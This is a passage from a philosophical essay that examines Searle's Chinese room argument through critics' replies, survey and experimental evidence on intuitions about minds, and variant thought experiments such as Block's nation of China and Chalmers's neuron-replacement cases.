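The best-known complaint about Searle's use of intuition came from Dennett (1980), in *The milk of human intentionality*, another of the comments published with Searle's paper. He called the Chinese room an "intuition pump", a story designed to bring out a particular judgement in the people who hear it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the term arose in his discussions with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Dennett had no objection to such stories in general and was fond of inventing them, but he thought this one got its result by presenting the case misleadingly. In 2013 he still called it "clearly a fallacious and misleading argument".

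Dennett's name for the Chinese room, an "intuition pump", has stuck, but it doesn't refute the argument. Galileo's story of a heavy stone tied to a light one is also designed to produce a particular judgement, and that judgement is correct. If heavy stones fall faster, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the two together are heavier than either and so should fall faster still. The story is convincing because we can say exactly which assumptions lead to the contradiction. To show that Searle's story is misleading, a critic has to identify what it makes us overlook. Dennett's other criticisms, including his point about speed, try to do this, and his case against the Chinese room depends on them.

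In an exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books, Dennett explained that he had put off the hard philosophical questions in his book until he had an elaborate theory to offer, and only then tried to show readers that they could live with its counterintuitive consequences. Searle had accused him of being evasive, and Dennett answered that he had warned readers from the start that he would challenge some of their "most deeply cherished intuitions". He also complained that Searle had only one argument and had been repeating it, basically unchanged, for years.

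The complaint about repetition has little force, since repeating a sound argument doesn't make it less sound. Dennett's method is reasonable, though, and is much like what Block and Wakefield recommend. But a reader who has spent several hundred pages learning to describe minds as machinery may find it natural to give up an intuition simply because he is now used to the theory. We could ask about his new judgement, as we do about the old one, whether he would have reached it even if the theory were false.

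### Searle's clear cases

Searle didn't accept that he was relying on intuitions in any objectionable sense. He relied on clear cases. Besides his own English and Chinese, he mentioned his car and his adding machine, which "understand nothing". We may say that a door with a photoelectric cell knows when to open, but Searle thought this was a metaphor and that everybody knew it. It would also be strange to call his ignorance of Chinese an intuition, since it is a fact about him that he could demonstrate by trying to read a Chinese newspaper.

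The intuition is right about the operator. People can be wrong about what they understand. In experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002, people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked. They had overestimated their understanding. Hauser suggests that Searle's operator might make the opposite mistake, understanding a whole language while thinking he understands none of it, but the experiments give no reason to expect that.

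The clear cases don't help much with the rest of the room. Clear cases of understanding and of its absence settle an unclear case when it resembles one group and not the other, but the room resembles an English speaker in what it can say and an adding machine in how it works. When naturalists in Europe first examined a platypus, they knew that moles were mammals and ducks weren't, but this didn't tell them how to classify a furry animal with a bill. They had to find out which similarities were important. Searle thinks that how the room works is what matters, and his critics mostly disagree. His certainty about cars and adding machines doesn't support either side.

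Searle could reply that the room is a clear case too, since almost everybody who hears the story agrees with him. Philosophers have now answered a survey on this.

### What philosophers say about the room

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked academic philosophers around the world whether the Chinese room understands. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, about 67 per cent of the 1,031 people who answered the question accepted or leaned towards "doesn't understand", 18 per cent towards "understands", and 15 per cent gave some other answer. Only 23 per cent of the philosophers invited completed the survey, and some of them chose to answer this question as an optional extra. But when the organisers corrected for the optional answers and for respondents' gender and field, the figures changed by less than two percentage points.

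Searle's verdict is the majority view, by nearly four to one among those who took a side. It is less clear what they were agreeing to, because they weren't told whether the question was about the operator or the whole room. They also weren't asked whether Searle's argument works. Copeland and the Churchlands all reject the argument, but they could all have answered "doesn't understand". Respondents could also give that answer without accepting Searle's view of computers in general. In the same survey, 39 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 27 per cent rejected it or leaned against it.

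It is tempting to treat 692 votes against 184 as strong evidence in itself. Here the calculation gives a surprising result. Suppose again that people say "no understanding" with probability 0.9 when there is none and 0.8 when there is some, and that each philosopher judges independently. Every vote for "doesn't understand" multiplies the odds against understanding by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Every vote for "understands" multiplies them by 0.1/0.2, which cuts them in half. Together the votes multiply the odds by

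$$1.125^{692} \times 0.5^{184} \approx 10^{-20}.$$

Suppose each respondent who took a side had an 80 per cent chance of saying no if the room understands, and a 90 per cent chance if it does not. The four-to-one majority against understanding would then be overwhelming evidence that the room understands, because the 79 per cent who said no is much closer to 80 than to 90. If the two chances were instead 70 and 80 per cent, the same votes would favour Searle by about fifty million to one.

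Neither number is reliable, because I made up the probabilities and philosophers who have read the same books don't judge independently. But the example shows why counting the philosophers who share the intuition can't show that it is right. To treat a majority as evidence, we have to compare it with the majority we would have seen if the intuition were wrong, and we don't know what that would have been.

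The votes are also related to people's other opinions. Accepting that the room understands had a correlation of −0.35 with accepting dualism, the view that the mind isn't physical. (A correlation of 0 would mean no relation, and −1 would mean perfect opposition.) This was one of the stronger links in the survey, where most answers were only weakly related. If some philosophers deny that the room understands because they are dualists, their votes give us no reason to agree beyond any reasons for dualism. The Chinese room could also have helped to make them dualists.

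### Experiments on seeing minds

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that asks ordinary people who or what understands Chinese in the Chinese room. This is surprising, because the case supposedly relies on what everyone finds obvious. Experiments on related questions do give some idea of what affects our judgements about minds.

In 2007 Eddy Nahmias, Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran asked people about agents whose decisions were completely caused by earlier events. Some participants read that the causes were chemical reactions and neural processes in the brain, and others read that they were thoughts, desires and plans. The first group was less willing to say that the agents acted freely or were responsible, yet both descriptions could be true of the same person making the same decision. If describing mechanisms has a similar effect on judgements about understanding, people will tend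 to deny understanding to anything they see described as machinery, including things that have it. This would make $P(N \mid U)$ high. But the experiment was about freedom and responsibility, and the effect may not carry over to understanding.

A 2010 study by Bryce Huebner suggests that the Chinese room intuition may not carry over completely to robots. He described characters who behaved like people and had either a human or a robot body, and either a human brain or a computer. Participants were about as willing to attribute beliefs to the characters with computers as to those with brains, but they were more reluctant to say that the characters with computers felt pain. The result for beliefs counts against Searle's prediction that we would stop crediting a robot with a mind once we learned that it ran on a program. Pinker offers a fictional counterexample from an episode of *The Twilight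 Zone*, in which a man falls in love with his companion even though he knows from the start that she is an android.

People make a similar distinction about groups. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz reported in 2008 that participants found it natural to say that a corporation believes or intends something but odd to say that it feels joy or pain. Ordinary people might be fairly willing to say that a room full of clerks understands Chinese if "understands" is more like "believes", but not if it is more like "feels". I don't know which it is, and this may be part of why the case divides people.

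Mark Phelan, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols argued in 2013 that when people accept a sentence about what a group thinks, they often mean that its members think it. "The family wants to go home" usually means that the parents and children want to go home. Anyone who reads "Does the room understand Chinese?" this way will look for a person in the room who understands it. The only person there is the operator, who doesn't, so the answer "no" would be correct, but it would only repeat the judgement about the operator. The PhilPapers question can be read the same way.

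Wording can also affect our judgements without our noticing. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no conscious experience. In *Zombie Intuitions* (2021), Eugen Fischer and Justin Sytsma suspected that the word itself was influencing people, because the zombies in films are mindless. They compared what people said about physical copies of humans called "zombies" and copies called "duplicates". The label made the kind of difference they had predicted, even though both versions described exact physical copies. They think associations with a word can go on influencing our judgement even when we know they don't apply.

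Many of the words in Searle's story might lead readers to imagine too small a system. "Rule book" suggests something like the rules of Monopoly, and "bits of paper" suggests a few scraps. A reader can know that the book would fill a library and still draw conclusions that are only true of a pamphlet. This is speculation, but it would be easy to test. An experimenter could describe the same system to one group as a man with some bits of paper and to another as an immense process with one human component. She could also ask separately whether the man understands and whether the whole system does, and include a brain described in the same mechanical way. The answers about the brain would be the most valuable, since they would give a first estimate of how often people deny understanding to something that has it.

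### Judging from the outside

Most people encounter conversational programs from the outside, as users, and many see signs of a mind. In 2023 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans whether ChatGPT was capable of having conscious experiences. Two thirds thought there was at least some possibility that it was, and people who used it more gave it higher ratings. In another American survey that year, about one in five adults said that some AI system was already sentient.

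In a survey published in 2025 by Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues, the typical member of the American public gave a 5 per cent chance that AI systems with subjective experience had existed by 2024, and a 30 per cent chance that they would by 2034. The typical answers from the 582 AI researchers surveyed were 1 and 25 per cent. These questions were about experience, so the answers aren't directly comparable with views on whether a program could understand Chinese, but they make it doubtful that everyone finds it obvious that a program couldn't have a mind.

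Searle's supporters can offer a debunking argument of their own. People have been seeing minds in programs since the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that turned users' statements back into questions. Weizenbaum was alarmed to find people confiding in it. If we are inclined to see a mind behind any fluent reply, we would see one in a chatbot whether or not it had one, so our impression is poor evidence that it does. The finding about heavy users fits this explanation, but it also fits the explanation that people who use a system more know more about it.

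I think the supporter of Searle is right about this, and that the two debunking arguments don't conflict. We tend to attribute understanding too easily when we look at a system's replies, and to deny it too easily when we look at the machinery. Other superficial features seem to matter too. Carey Morewedge and colleagues found in 2007 that people see more of a mind in things that move at about human speed. If we discount our impression that chatbots understand, we can't treat our impression that the room doesn't understand as an established fact.

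### Whether philosophers are better judges

One defence of the intuition is that some people's judgements are worth more than others'. A doctor sees things in an X-ray that a patient misses. Philosophers spend years studying imaginary cases, so perhaps they are better at keeping track of what a story stipulates and less likely to be misled by a word like "zombie". On this view, it doesn't matter much what ordinary people would say about the Chinese room, and the 67 per cent is the relevant figure.

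Philosophical training probably helps people read a thought experiment carefully. But doctors get better at reading X-rays partly because they later find out whether the patient had a broken rib. Philosophers get no such feedback on whether the room understands Chinese, so practice could make their judgements quicker and more confident without making them more accurate.

The evidence on philosophers' judgements is mixed. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which professional philosophers considered moral dilemmas affected their answers, as it does for other people. The PhilPapers Survey also found this effect when it asked whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Among philosophers who refused to push the man, 33 per cent also refused to divert the trolley if they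 had seen the footbridge question first, compared with about 16 per cent if they had seen it second. The organisers looked for a similar effect between the Chinese room and a question about which beings are conscious, and found no significant one. That is some evidence that philosophers' opinions about the room are stable, but stable opinions can still be wrong, and many of the philosophers had presumably made up their minds long before they took the survey.

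Philosophers also sometimes disagree with everybody else. *Expert or Esoteric?* (2020) compared philosophers' judgements about knowledge with those of laypeople and academics in other fields. In one standard case, a person looks at a stopped clock at the moment when it happens to be right. Most philosophers say that he doesn't know what time it is, although his belief is true and he has a good reason for it. Laypeople and other academics were much more willing to say that people in such cases do know. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery (2010) found another difference in a study of attitudes to a simple robot. Ordinary people were willing to say that the robot saw red but not that it felt pain, whereas philosophers tended to deny both.

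Where philosophers' intuitions differ from those of other academics, philosophers may be noticing something that the others miss. Or they may have learned a special way of using words such as "know" and "see" and mistaken it for insight. The second explanation is a bit more plausible than it would be if only laypeople disagreed, because the other academics are also trained to think carefully. Philosophers themselves are divided about relying on intuition. In the PhilPapers Survey, 49 per cent counted intuition-based philosophy among the most useful or important methods, and 29 per cent rejected it or leaned against it.

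If expertise does count, the relevant experts are probably people who know about both minds and computation. As a rough comparison, among survey respondents who took a side, 40 per cent of specialists in the philosophy of cognitive science said that the room understands, against 19 per cent of other philosophers. The other 60 per cent of the specialists agreed with Searle. People who already like computational theories of mind may be more likely to go into the field, so we can't conclude that studying it changes anyone's opinion. But the expertise defence was supposed to make us more confident in the common verdict, and the specialists, who are probably best placed to judge, doubt it more than other philosophers do.

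## Variations of the scenario that change the verdict

One way to find out what an intuition depends on is to change the story a little and see whether the intuition changes too. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett proposed doing this systematically when they reprinted Searle's paper in *The Mind's I*, their 1981 anthology. The commentary, which Hofstadter signed, treats the Chinese room as the product of an imaginary thought-experiment generator with five knobs:

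1. The material, such as neurons, water pipes, paper, or toilet paper and stones.
2. The level of detail at which the system imitates a brain, from the particles inside atoms, through cells, up to concepts and ideas.
3. The physical size of the system.
4. The size and nature of the operator, whom Hofstadter calls a demon and who need not be alive.
5. The speed at which the operator works.

The Chinese room has several features that can be varied. The simulation is made of paper, models concepts and ideas, fills a room, and is run by a human being who performs one operation every few seconds. Readers can also choose a point of view. Hofstadter imagines the simulated Chinese speaker as a woman, and complains that Searle lets us see the situation only through the eyes of the "demon", the person running the simulation. He thinks we easily go along with this because the demon is our size, speaks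 our language and works at about our speed, whereas the woman would be lucky to produce one answer a century.

Changing one feature of the scenario at a time is harder than it sounds, but it helps because otherwise we can't tell which change altered the verdict.

### Haugeland's demon

Hofstadter's main example comes from John Haugeland's 1980 comment on Searle. A woman's neurons can no longer pass chemical signals to one another, but a tiny, extremely fast demon lives in her brain. Whenever a neuron would have released its chemicals, he tickles the next neuron with exactly the same effect, so she goes on talking as if she were healthy.

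Searle agreed that this woman would understand what she said. He thought her neurons still had the right causal powers and only needed some help. He added that if somebody had to wake him every morning by massaging his head, that wouldn't show that his brain lacked the capacity for consciousness.

In Haugeland's variation, a demon reproduces the causal processes in a woman's brain, and Searle considers whether the woman understands Chinese, not whether the demon does. The demon may know no Chinese, so even Searle doesn't think that an operator's ignorance always settles whether there is understanding in the system. He treats this case differently from the Chinese room because the demon reproduces the brain's causal processes rather than merely describing them. His argument against the room must therefore depend on that difference, because the operator's ignorance of Chinese isn't enough by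 itself.

However, all five knobs are set differently in the Chinese room and in Haugeland's case. Hofstadter tries to bring the two cases closer by enlarging the woman's brain to the size of the Earth, so that the demon can be as big as a person and work at a person's pace. A brain 15 centimetres long would grow by a factor of about 85 million, and the gap between two neurons, roughly 20 nanometres, would become 1.7 metres, about a person's height. If the brain has $10^{14}$ connections, each passes one signal a second, and the demon handles one signal a second, he will need about three million years to produce one second of her thought. Hofstadter says that anyone who listened to the woman before her brain was enlarged should still listen to her.

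At this scale, a sodium ion would be about as wide as a marble, but a marble doesn't behave like a sodium ion. Hofstadter assumes that any chemical process could be enlarged to a size we can see. If that assumption is wrong, changing the brain's size also changes its material, and Searle can say that the enlarged brain has lost the causal powers of the original.

Hofstadter's list also leaves out what the operator can learn about his symbols. Dennett suggested a variation in which the robot the operator controls is his own body. Searle answered that if one of his rules was to pass the salt whenever somebody held up a certain squiggle, he would soon guess what the squiggle meant, and would be starting to learn Chinese. He could just as easily describe the case so that no such guess was possible. Dennett's variation is the only one that changes the verdict about the operator himself, because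 it gives him evidence he lacks in the original story.

### Water pipes

Searle answered what he called the brain simulator reply with a variation of his own. In that reply, the program simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker while she understands a story and answers questions about it, rather than using stored information about restaurants, as Schank's program did. His opponents asked how we can say that she understands the story if the machine doesn't.

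Searle first remarks that this is an odd thing for a supporter of strong AI to say, because he had thought the whole idea was that we could understand the mind without knowing how the brain works. He then has the man in the room operate a huge system of water pipes and valves instead of manipulating symbols. The system has one connection for each synapse (the junction between two neurons) in the Chinese speaker's brain. When the man receives Chinese characters, he looks up which valves to open and close. After he has turned the right ones, an answer in Chinese comes out at the far end.

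Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argues that the two together don't understand it either, because the man could in principle do all the "neuron firings" in his imagination and still not understand Chinese. He concludes that the simulation copies the wrong things about the brain, because it has the pattern of the firings, which he calls their "formal shadow", but not the power to produce mental states.

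This variation simulates synapses instead of concepts, but the answers are as good as in the original room and the human operator still knows no Chinese. If the verdict stays the same, it supports the principle that copying the organisation of a brain isn't enough for understanding, however fine the copy. That would seriously undermine the view that Searle was right about Schank's programs but wrong about more brainlike ones. Andy Clark took this view in his 1991 book *Microcognition*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defended "microfunctionalism", the position that the organisation that matters for the mind is as fine-grained as a network of neurons.

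Searle also changed the material, replacing his opponents' proposed computer with plumbing, which seems even less likely to think. A fairer test would keep the computer and change only the program.

The man isn't needed in Searle's water-pipe version of the scenario. If the pipes are connected like neurons, the water could open and close the valves itself, as it does in a toilet cistern. Without the man, nobody can memorise the pipes or report that he doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle's argument rests only on the intuition that waterworks can't understand anything.

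### A nation and a brain full of minds

Ned Block's 1978 nation of China thought experiment uses very many operators instead of one. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with the Chinese language.) Every citizen has a telephone and a list of numbers. At a set time, certain citizens call the people on their lists, who call the people on theirs, and so on, without anyone needing to speak. The lists ensure that the pattern of calls matches the pattern in which neurons activate one another when somebody is in a particular mental state, such as pain. Lawrence Davis had presented a similar case at MIT in 1974, with a giant robot run by offices full of people who do their ordinary work while the robot is supposedly in agony.

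Block keeps the pattern of activity fixed and replaces each neuron with a person. Most people find it hard to believe that a nation arranged this way would itself be in pain, apart from any pain its citizens felt. That verdict supports the principle that a system can have the functional organisation of a mind and feel nothing. But in 2002 Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on AI, considered a hundred trillion people simulating the brain of a Chinese speaker, and said that the system would certainly know Chinese and that nobody was in a position to say it wasn't conscious.

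In 1984, David Cole varied the scenario by imagining that each of his own neurons was conscious and aware of being doused with chemicals, of firing, and of squirting chemicals at its neighbours. Cole argues that such neurons would find it implausible that this activity produced a further mind that could understand English, but they would be wrong, because it produces his. Even if the neurons thought only in Chinese, together they could make up a man who understood English and no Chinese.

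This variation is better controlled than most of the others because the system matches an ordinary brain in material, level of detail, size and speed, and differs only in that its parts have minds. It supports the principle that the parts of a system are poor judges of what the whole can do.

Block's defenders could answer that Cole assumes what he needs to prove. We know that a brain made of ordinary neurons produces a mind, but not that a brain made of conscious ones would. In 1967 Hilary Putnam proposed a rule of this sort, that nothing that can feel pain is made of parts that can also feel pain. Block rejected the rule. He described a region of space where minuscule people fly spaceships the size of elementary particles, in formations that behave like ordinary atoms. A visitor who lived there for some years, eating the local food, would end up with a body made of these ships. It seems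 absurd to say that he would gradually stop having a mind because the ships had conscious pilots.

Block's two cases lead to opposite verdicts. He could reconcile them by pointing out that the visitor's brain still works by the usual chemistry, with the little people far below the level of the neurons, while in the nation people do the neurons' job. That difference may matter, but it means the trouble with the nation isn't simply that it is made up of people.

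### Replacing a brain piece by piece

In his 1980 comment on Searle, the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined someone gradually replacing your brain cells with computer chips, each of which responded to its inputs exactly as the original cell had. He suggested sarcastically that, if Searle were right, you would go on talking as you do now but would "eventually stop meaning anything by it". Your body, your behaviour and your brain's organisation stay the same, and only its material changes. Most people who take the example seriously think that you would go on meaning what you said, which supports the principle that meaning depends on the brain's organisation rather than its material.

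Searle rejected only the idea that a program is enough by itself to produce a mind. He never ruled out a mind made of silicon, so he can accept Pylyshyn's case if the new material is suitable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a version of neuron replacement that is harder for Searle because he operates the replacements himself. A disease is destroying a man's neurons. When the first one fails, surgeons install an artificial neuron beside it, which Searle controls by radio from the Chinese room. Neither he nor the patient knows this. A light goes on in the room whenever other neurons stimulate the artificial one. Searle then works valves and switches according to his program, and the artificial neuron releases its chemicals. As the disease spreads, he takes over more and more of the brain's work. Nobody else will notice any difference. The question is whether the patient will, and if so,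 when.

With a single neuron, the case is almost realistic, because some neurons fire only about once a second and a quick operator might keep up. He could not keep up with a thousand, so to keep the patient's behaviour the same, we have to imagine a faster operator as the disease advances.

The best-known argument from replacement is in David Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. Suppose that a silicon copy of a person, with the same functional organisation, would have no experiences. Then if the person's neurons were replaced one by one until only the copy remained, the experiences would have to disappear somewhere along the way. They might vanish all at once, but it is hard to believe that replacing one neuron could wipe out a whole field of vivid experience. Or they might fade. Halfway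 along there would be someone who sees only tepid pink when he looks at a bright red shirt, yet sincerely insists that it is bright red. He would be rational and attentive, but wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he rejects the supposition that the silicon copy would have no experiences.

Chalmers's argument from "dancing" qualia concerns copies whose experiences differ from the original's. Suppose your silicon copy sees blue where you see red. If we replace your brain a tenth at a time, some two neighbouring stages must have noticeably different experiences. Suppose we install the silicon tenth that separates those stages as a backup circuit in your head, with a switch. As someone flips the switch back and forth, the shirt in front of you looks red, then blue, then red again. But the organisation of your brain hasn't changed, so you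 can't do or say anything to show that you have noticed. Chalmers thinks we should reject this possibility too.

### When both verdicts can't be right

In his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers described a series of changes that turns a brain into something very like the Chinese room. First, a tiny demon replaces each neuron and records that neuron's state on a slip of paper. Then demons take over their neighbours' work until a single demon is rushing between billions of slips of paper, which could also be replaced with pipes.

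Number the stages from 0, an ordinary Chinese speaker, to $n$, the demon with his paper or pipes, and let $U(k)$ mean that there is understanding of Chinese at stage $k$. Anyone who accepts that the speaker understands Chinese, and also accepts Searle's verdict on the last stage, has to accept that

$$U(0) \wedge \neg U(n) \;\rightarrow\; \exists k\, \big(U(k) \wedge \neg U(k+1)\big).$$

Understanding must disappear at some step, although the answers stay just as good. If understanding comes in degrees, the loss can be spread over about $10^{11}$ steps, one for each neuron, and each step needs to remove only a hundred-billionth of it on average. But nobody else could see the loss, because the speaker would go on explaining what a hamburger is while he understood less and less of the explanation.

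Three claims are therefore in conflict. Let $W$ be the claim that the final system understands nothing, $R$ that no step along the way removes any understanding, and $S$ that such a series is possible. If the original speaker understands Chinese, these can't all be true, and so

$$P(W) + P(R) + P(S) \leq 2.$$

Someone who is 90 per cent confident of each of the three claims has a total confidence of 2.7 and must reduce it by 0.7. The conflict shows that at least one of the claims is false but not which, and a supporter of Searle may prefer to keep $W$.

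Searle gave up $R$, or at least was willing to. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he imagined silicon chips gradually replacing his own brain. The possible results he described included nothing changing, and his conscious experience shrinking while his behaviour stayed the same. In the second case, doctors would hold up a red object and ask what he saw. He would want to cry out that he was going blind, but would hear his own voice saying that he saw a red object.

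This story is horrible but not contradictory. Chalmers objects that the thought "I'm going blind" seems to have nowhere to occur. The remaining neurons fire exactly as they would have before the operation, and the chips do what the missing neurons would have done. If Searle is thinking something new and desperate, no part of his brain is working differently because of it. Searle would do better to say that his experience would fade without his coming to believe that it had, but this is again the case of the rational man who is wrong about everything he sees.

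The man who doesn't notice his qualia changing may be less absurd than Chalmers thinks. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) points out that if the signals from the back of the brain to the front are identical before and after the switch, introspection could easily miss a real change in experience. A reader defended Chalmers by saying he had only called dancing qualia very implausible, not contradictory. But if Schwitzgebel is right about introspection, we should expect the man not to notice.

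Schwitzgebel later added what he called the audience problem, in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024). Chalmers's argument is meant to persuade people who doubt that silicon can be conscious. Its evidence that nothing has faded is the word of the person with chips in his head, who would say the same thing even if his experience had faded. People who doubted a robot's word about its experiences have little reason to believe him, especially once most of his brain is silicon. This seems to be the most damaging objection, because the replacement story guarantees the testimony that makes it convincing. The water-pipe story has the opposite defect, since we would probably deny that plumbing understood anything even if it did.

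In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen offers another way to reject $R$. He suggests that consciousness has vague boundaries and depends on the activity of the whole brain, so someone can deny that the silicon copy is conscious without accepting a long middle stretch of faded experience.

One can also reject $S$. Mogensen notes that Chalmers's principle is about what the laws of nature allow, and that those laws may severely limit which materials can have the organisation of a brain. Chalmers's single demon would have to break them to keep up with a living brain. Light takes about half a billionth of a second to cross a human head, and in that time a brain with $10^{14}$ connections, each passing one signal a second, would need some 50,000 visits from him. At a lawful speed, he would be too slow for the system to hold a normal conversation or control a body, so its behaviour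 would change. Someone could then trust both verdicts, because no series of harmless steps would connect the two cases. But this helps Searle less than it might seem to, since he would have to admit that a fast computer could differ from his pipes in a way that matters.

### Experience and understanding

Chalmers uses the replacement arguments to claim that functional organisation fully determines conscious experience, whereas Searle's original paper was about understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, though, Chalmers thinks Searle's later writings show that consciousness was the real issue all along, because Searle regards it as necessary for thoughts to be about anything. If so, Searle can't dismiss the arguments as irrelevant and needs a reason to think that the replacement would eliminate experience.

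Pylyshyn's case is more useful than Chalmers's to people who separate understanding from experience, because they can ask directly whether the man with chips in his head still knows what a hamburger is. It is very natural to say that he does. But unlike the room, he has eaten hamburgers, he can point to one, and his words for them go back to those meals. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state has genuine content only if it has the right history of learning or natural selection. On that view, the man could keep his understanding, while a newly built machine with the same organisation would have none. So we can accept that the man understands and still doubt that a program confined to text would understand anything.

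The replacement cases also keep the organisation of a brain, which most programs don't have. At best they show that some program would understand, if it imitated a brain closely enough. Strong AI claims no more than that, but the cases don't show that every program with equally good answers understands them.

### Thinking meat

The story about doubtful aliens that Pinker cited is Terry Bisson's "They're Made Out of Meat" (1991). Two aliens discuss a species they have discovered. One reports that its members are made entirely of meat. The other suggests that they must have a machine brain or go through only a brief meat stage, and keeps asking what does the thinking. He is appalled to learn that the meat does it, and that the creatures talk by flapping their meat at each other. The two agree to erase the records and mark that part of the galaxy as unoccupied.

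Bisson's story changes only who is judging human beings, and that is enough to change the verdict. The sceptical alien finds thinking meat incredible, but he eventually accepts it because his colleague has examined humans thoroughly and found that they built the machines that send out their radio signals. The story is therefore a good reply to someone who rejects thinking machines because of what they are made of, though it gives no reason to believe that any particular machine thinks.

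### Equal and opposite

Paul Thagard, a philosopher of cognitive science, proposed in 2013 that every thought experiment in philosophy has an equal and opposite one. This is probably true of most thought experiments about minds, and the variations on the Chinese room seem to support it. We can set Cole's neurons against Block's nation, and the man with chips in his head against the water pipes.

Variations that oppose Searle probably don't always deserve equal weight. Cole changes one thing about an ordinary brain, so if his verdict differs from Block's, that change is the first thing to examine. Hofstadter's Earth-sized brain changes several things at once and depends on chemistry that wouldn't work.

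Some thought experiments can't be cancelled by an opposing story. Copeland's cleaner is enough to refute the inference from part to whole, which would still be invalid even if a thousand other companies had never sold pyjamas to Korea. Searle also needs only one counterexample, so his opponents have to show that he is wrong about the system he described. An opposing story can do this only if a difference between the two stories explains why his misled us.

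Thagard also said that self-driving cars had refuted Searle's argument. They haven't, because Searle never denied that a program could steer a car.

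## What imagined cases can settle about machine minds

An imagined case can miss its target just as Thagard's self-driving cars did, by not being an example of anything the claim rules out. If someone claims that whatever has a property $F$ must also have a property $G$, a critic needs to show that

$$\Diamond\, \exists x\, \big(F(x) \wedge \neg G(x)\big),$$

or in words: something could have $F$ without $G$. The imagined thing has to be possible in the sense that the claim covers, it has to have $F$, and the judgement that it lacks $G$ has to be right.

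### Kinds of possibility

A case is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, physically possible if the laws of nature allow it, and practically possible if somebody could bring it about. A bridge from Ireland to Canada may be physically possible, but nobody could build one. A table of answers for an hour's conversation is logically possible but would be too large to fit in the universe.

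Whether a counterexample must be physically possible or only logically possible depends on the claim. A story about a magic candle doesn't refute a chemist who says that candles need oxygen to burn, because she is talking about the laws of this world. But strong AI is the claim that the right program guarantees understanding in anything that runs it, so an operator who is only logically possible is enough for a counterexample. If someone made the weaker claim that the laws of nature connect the right program with understanding, Searle would need an operator who obeys those laws. A relay of clerks working for thousands of years might qualify, but then no single person would run the whole program and be able to report not understanding Chinese.

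The philosopher Roy Sorensen argued in 1992 that being bizarre disqualifies a thought experiment only if the case is impossible in a way that matters to the claim. Damper calls this too cryptic in *Dead but Not Yet Buried*, but the candle suggests one way to understand it.

Jerry Fodor attacked a different condition in 1991, when he denied that Searle's operator runs the program at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted to define running a program so that each symbol directly causes the next step, with no person in between. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate of "all the zillions of criticisms" he had received. Fodor can define the term as he likes, but if understanding depends on how the steps cause one another, as well as on which steps occur, then the program alone doesn't guarantee understanding, which is most of what Searle wanted to prove.

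### Two versions of strong AI

Simon and Eisenstadt's distinction between "logical" and "empirical" strong AI helps to show what the room could refute. The logical version says that any program that passes the Turing test must understand, so a single possible program that passes without understanding would refute it. If Searle is right about the whole room, the room is such a case, but Block's answer table may already have refuted the logical version. Simon and Eisenstadt therefore gave up very little when they conceded this version to Searle.

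The empirical version says that engineers could program a computer to meet our ordinary criteria for understanding. Let $R(x,C)$ again mean that $x$ runs program $C$, let $K(x)$ mean that $x$ convincingly meets those criteria, and let $\Diamond_p$ stand for practical possibility. The claim is then

$$\Diamond_p\, \exists C\, \exists x\, \big(R(x,C) \wedge K(x)\big).$$

The room can't refute the empirical version. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no single swan can refute the claim that some are black. Searle's target, the claim that *some* program guarantees understanding, falls between the two versions in strength. It is stronger than the empirical one because it says that the program would give understanding to anything that ran it.

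Searle could accept some versions of empirical strong AI, since he allowed that an artificial machine might think, though never solely because of its program. Simon and Eisenstadt said that computers learn what words apply to by associating them with things their sensors detect. This is close to the robot reply, and it means they weren't defending programs confined to text.

They also compared the room to Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unconscious cues from his trainer. They thought close observation would expose the man in the room too. It would show that the man knows no Chinese, but everyone in the dispute except a few critics already agrees on that. The comparison is also poor because Hans failed when his questioner didn't know the answer, whereas the room would still answer correctly.

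### Judging strange cases

The philosopher of science John Norton holds that a thought experiment is an argument told as a story. He says that thought experiments can only reveal "the hidden consequences of and relations between facts that we already know" (quoted in Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, 2026). On this view, a thought experiment is no better than its premises. James Robert Brown disagrees, and describes thought experiments as a kind of science done in "the laboratory of the mind", with as much power to produce knowledge as physical experiments.

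Norton's view is the more useful one here. Writing out Searle's story as an argument shows that it needs the premise that if the operator doesn't understand Chinese, nothing does. The baskets of symbols and the slips of paper make the story vivid, but they don't support that premise. Writing out the conclusion helps too. Ajmani and colleagues, who adopt Norton's view and recommend thought experiments to technology designers, use the Chinese room as an example and say Searle concluded that a human could reach a state of understanding that a machine never could. But Searle thought brains were machines, so that was not his conclusion.

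Even a valid argument needs true premises, and some of Searle's are judgements about a very odd case. Edouard Machery, in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), argued that we should usually suspend judgement about such cases, because the ones philosophers favour tend to be unusual, to separate things that normally go together, and to contain irrelevant details that influence us. Searle's story has all these features. Among people, for example, sensible answers to unexpected questions nearly always come with understanding, and Searle designed the story to separate the two.

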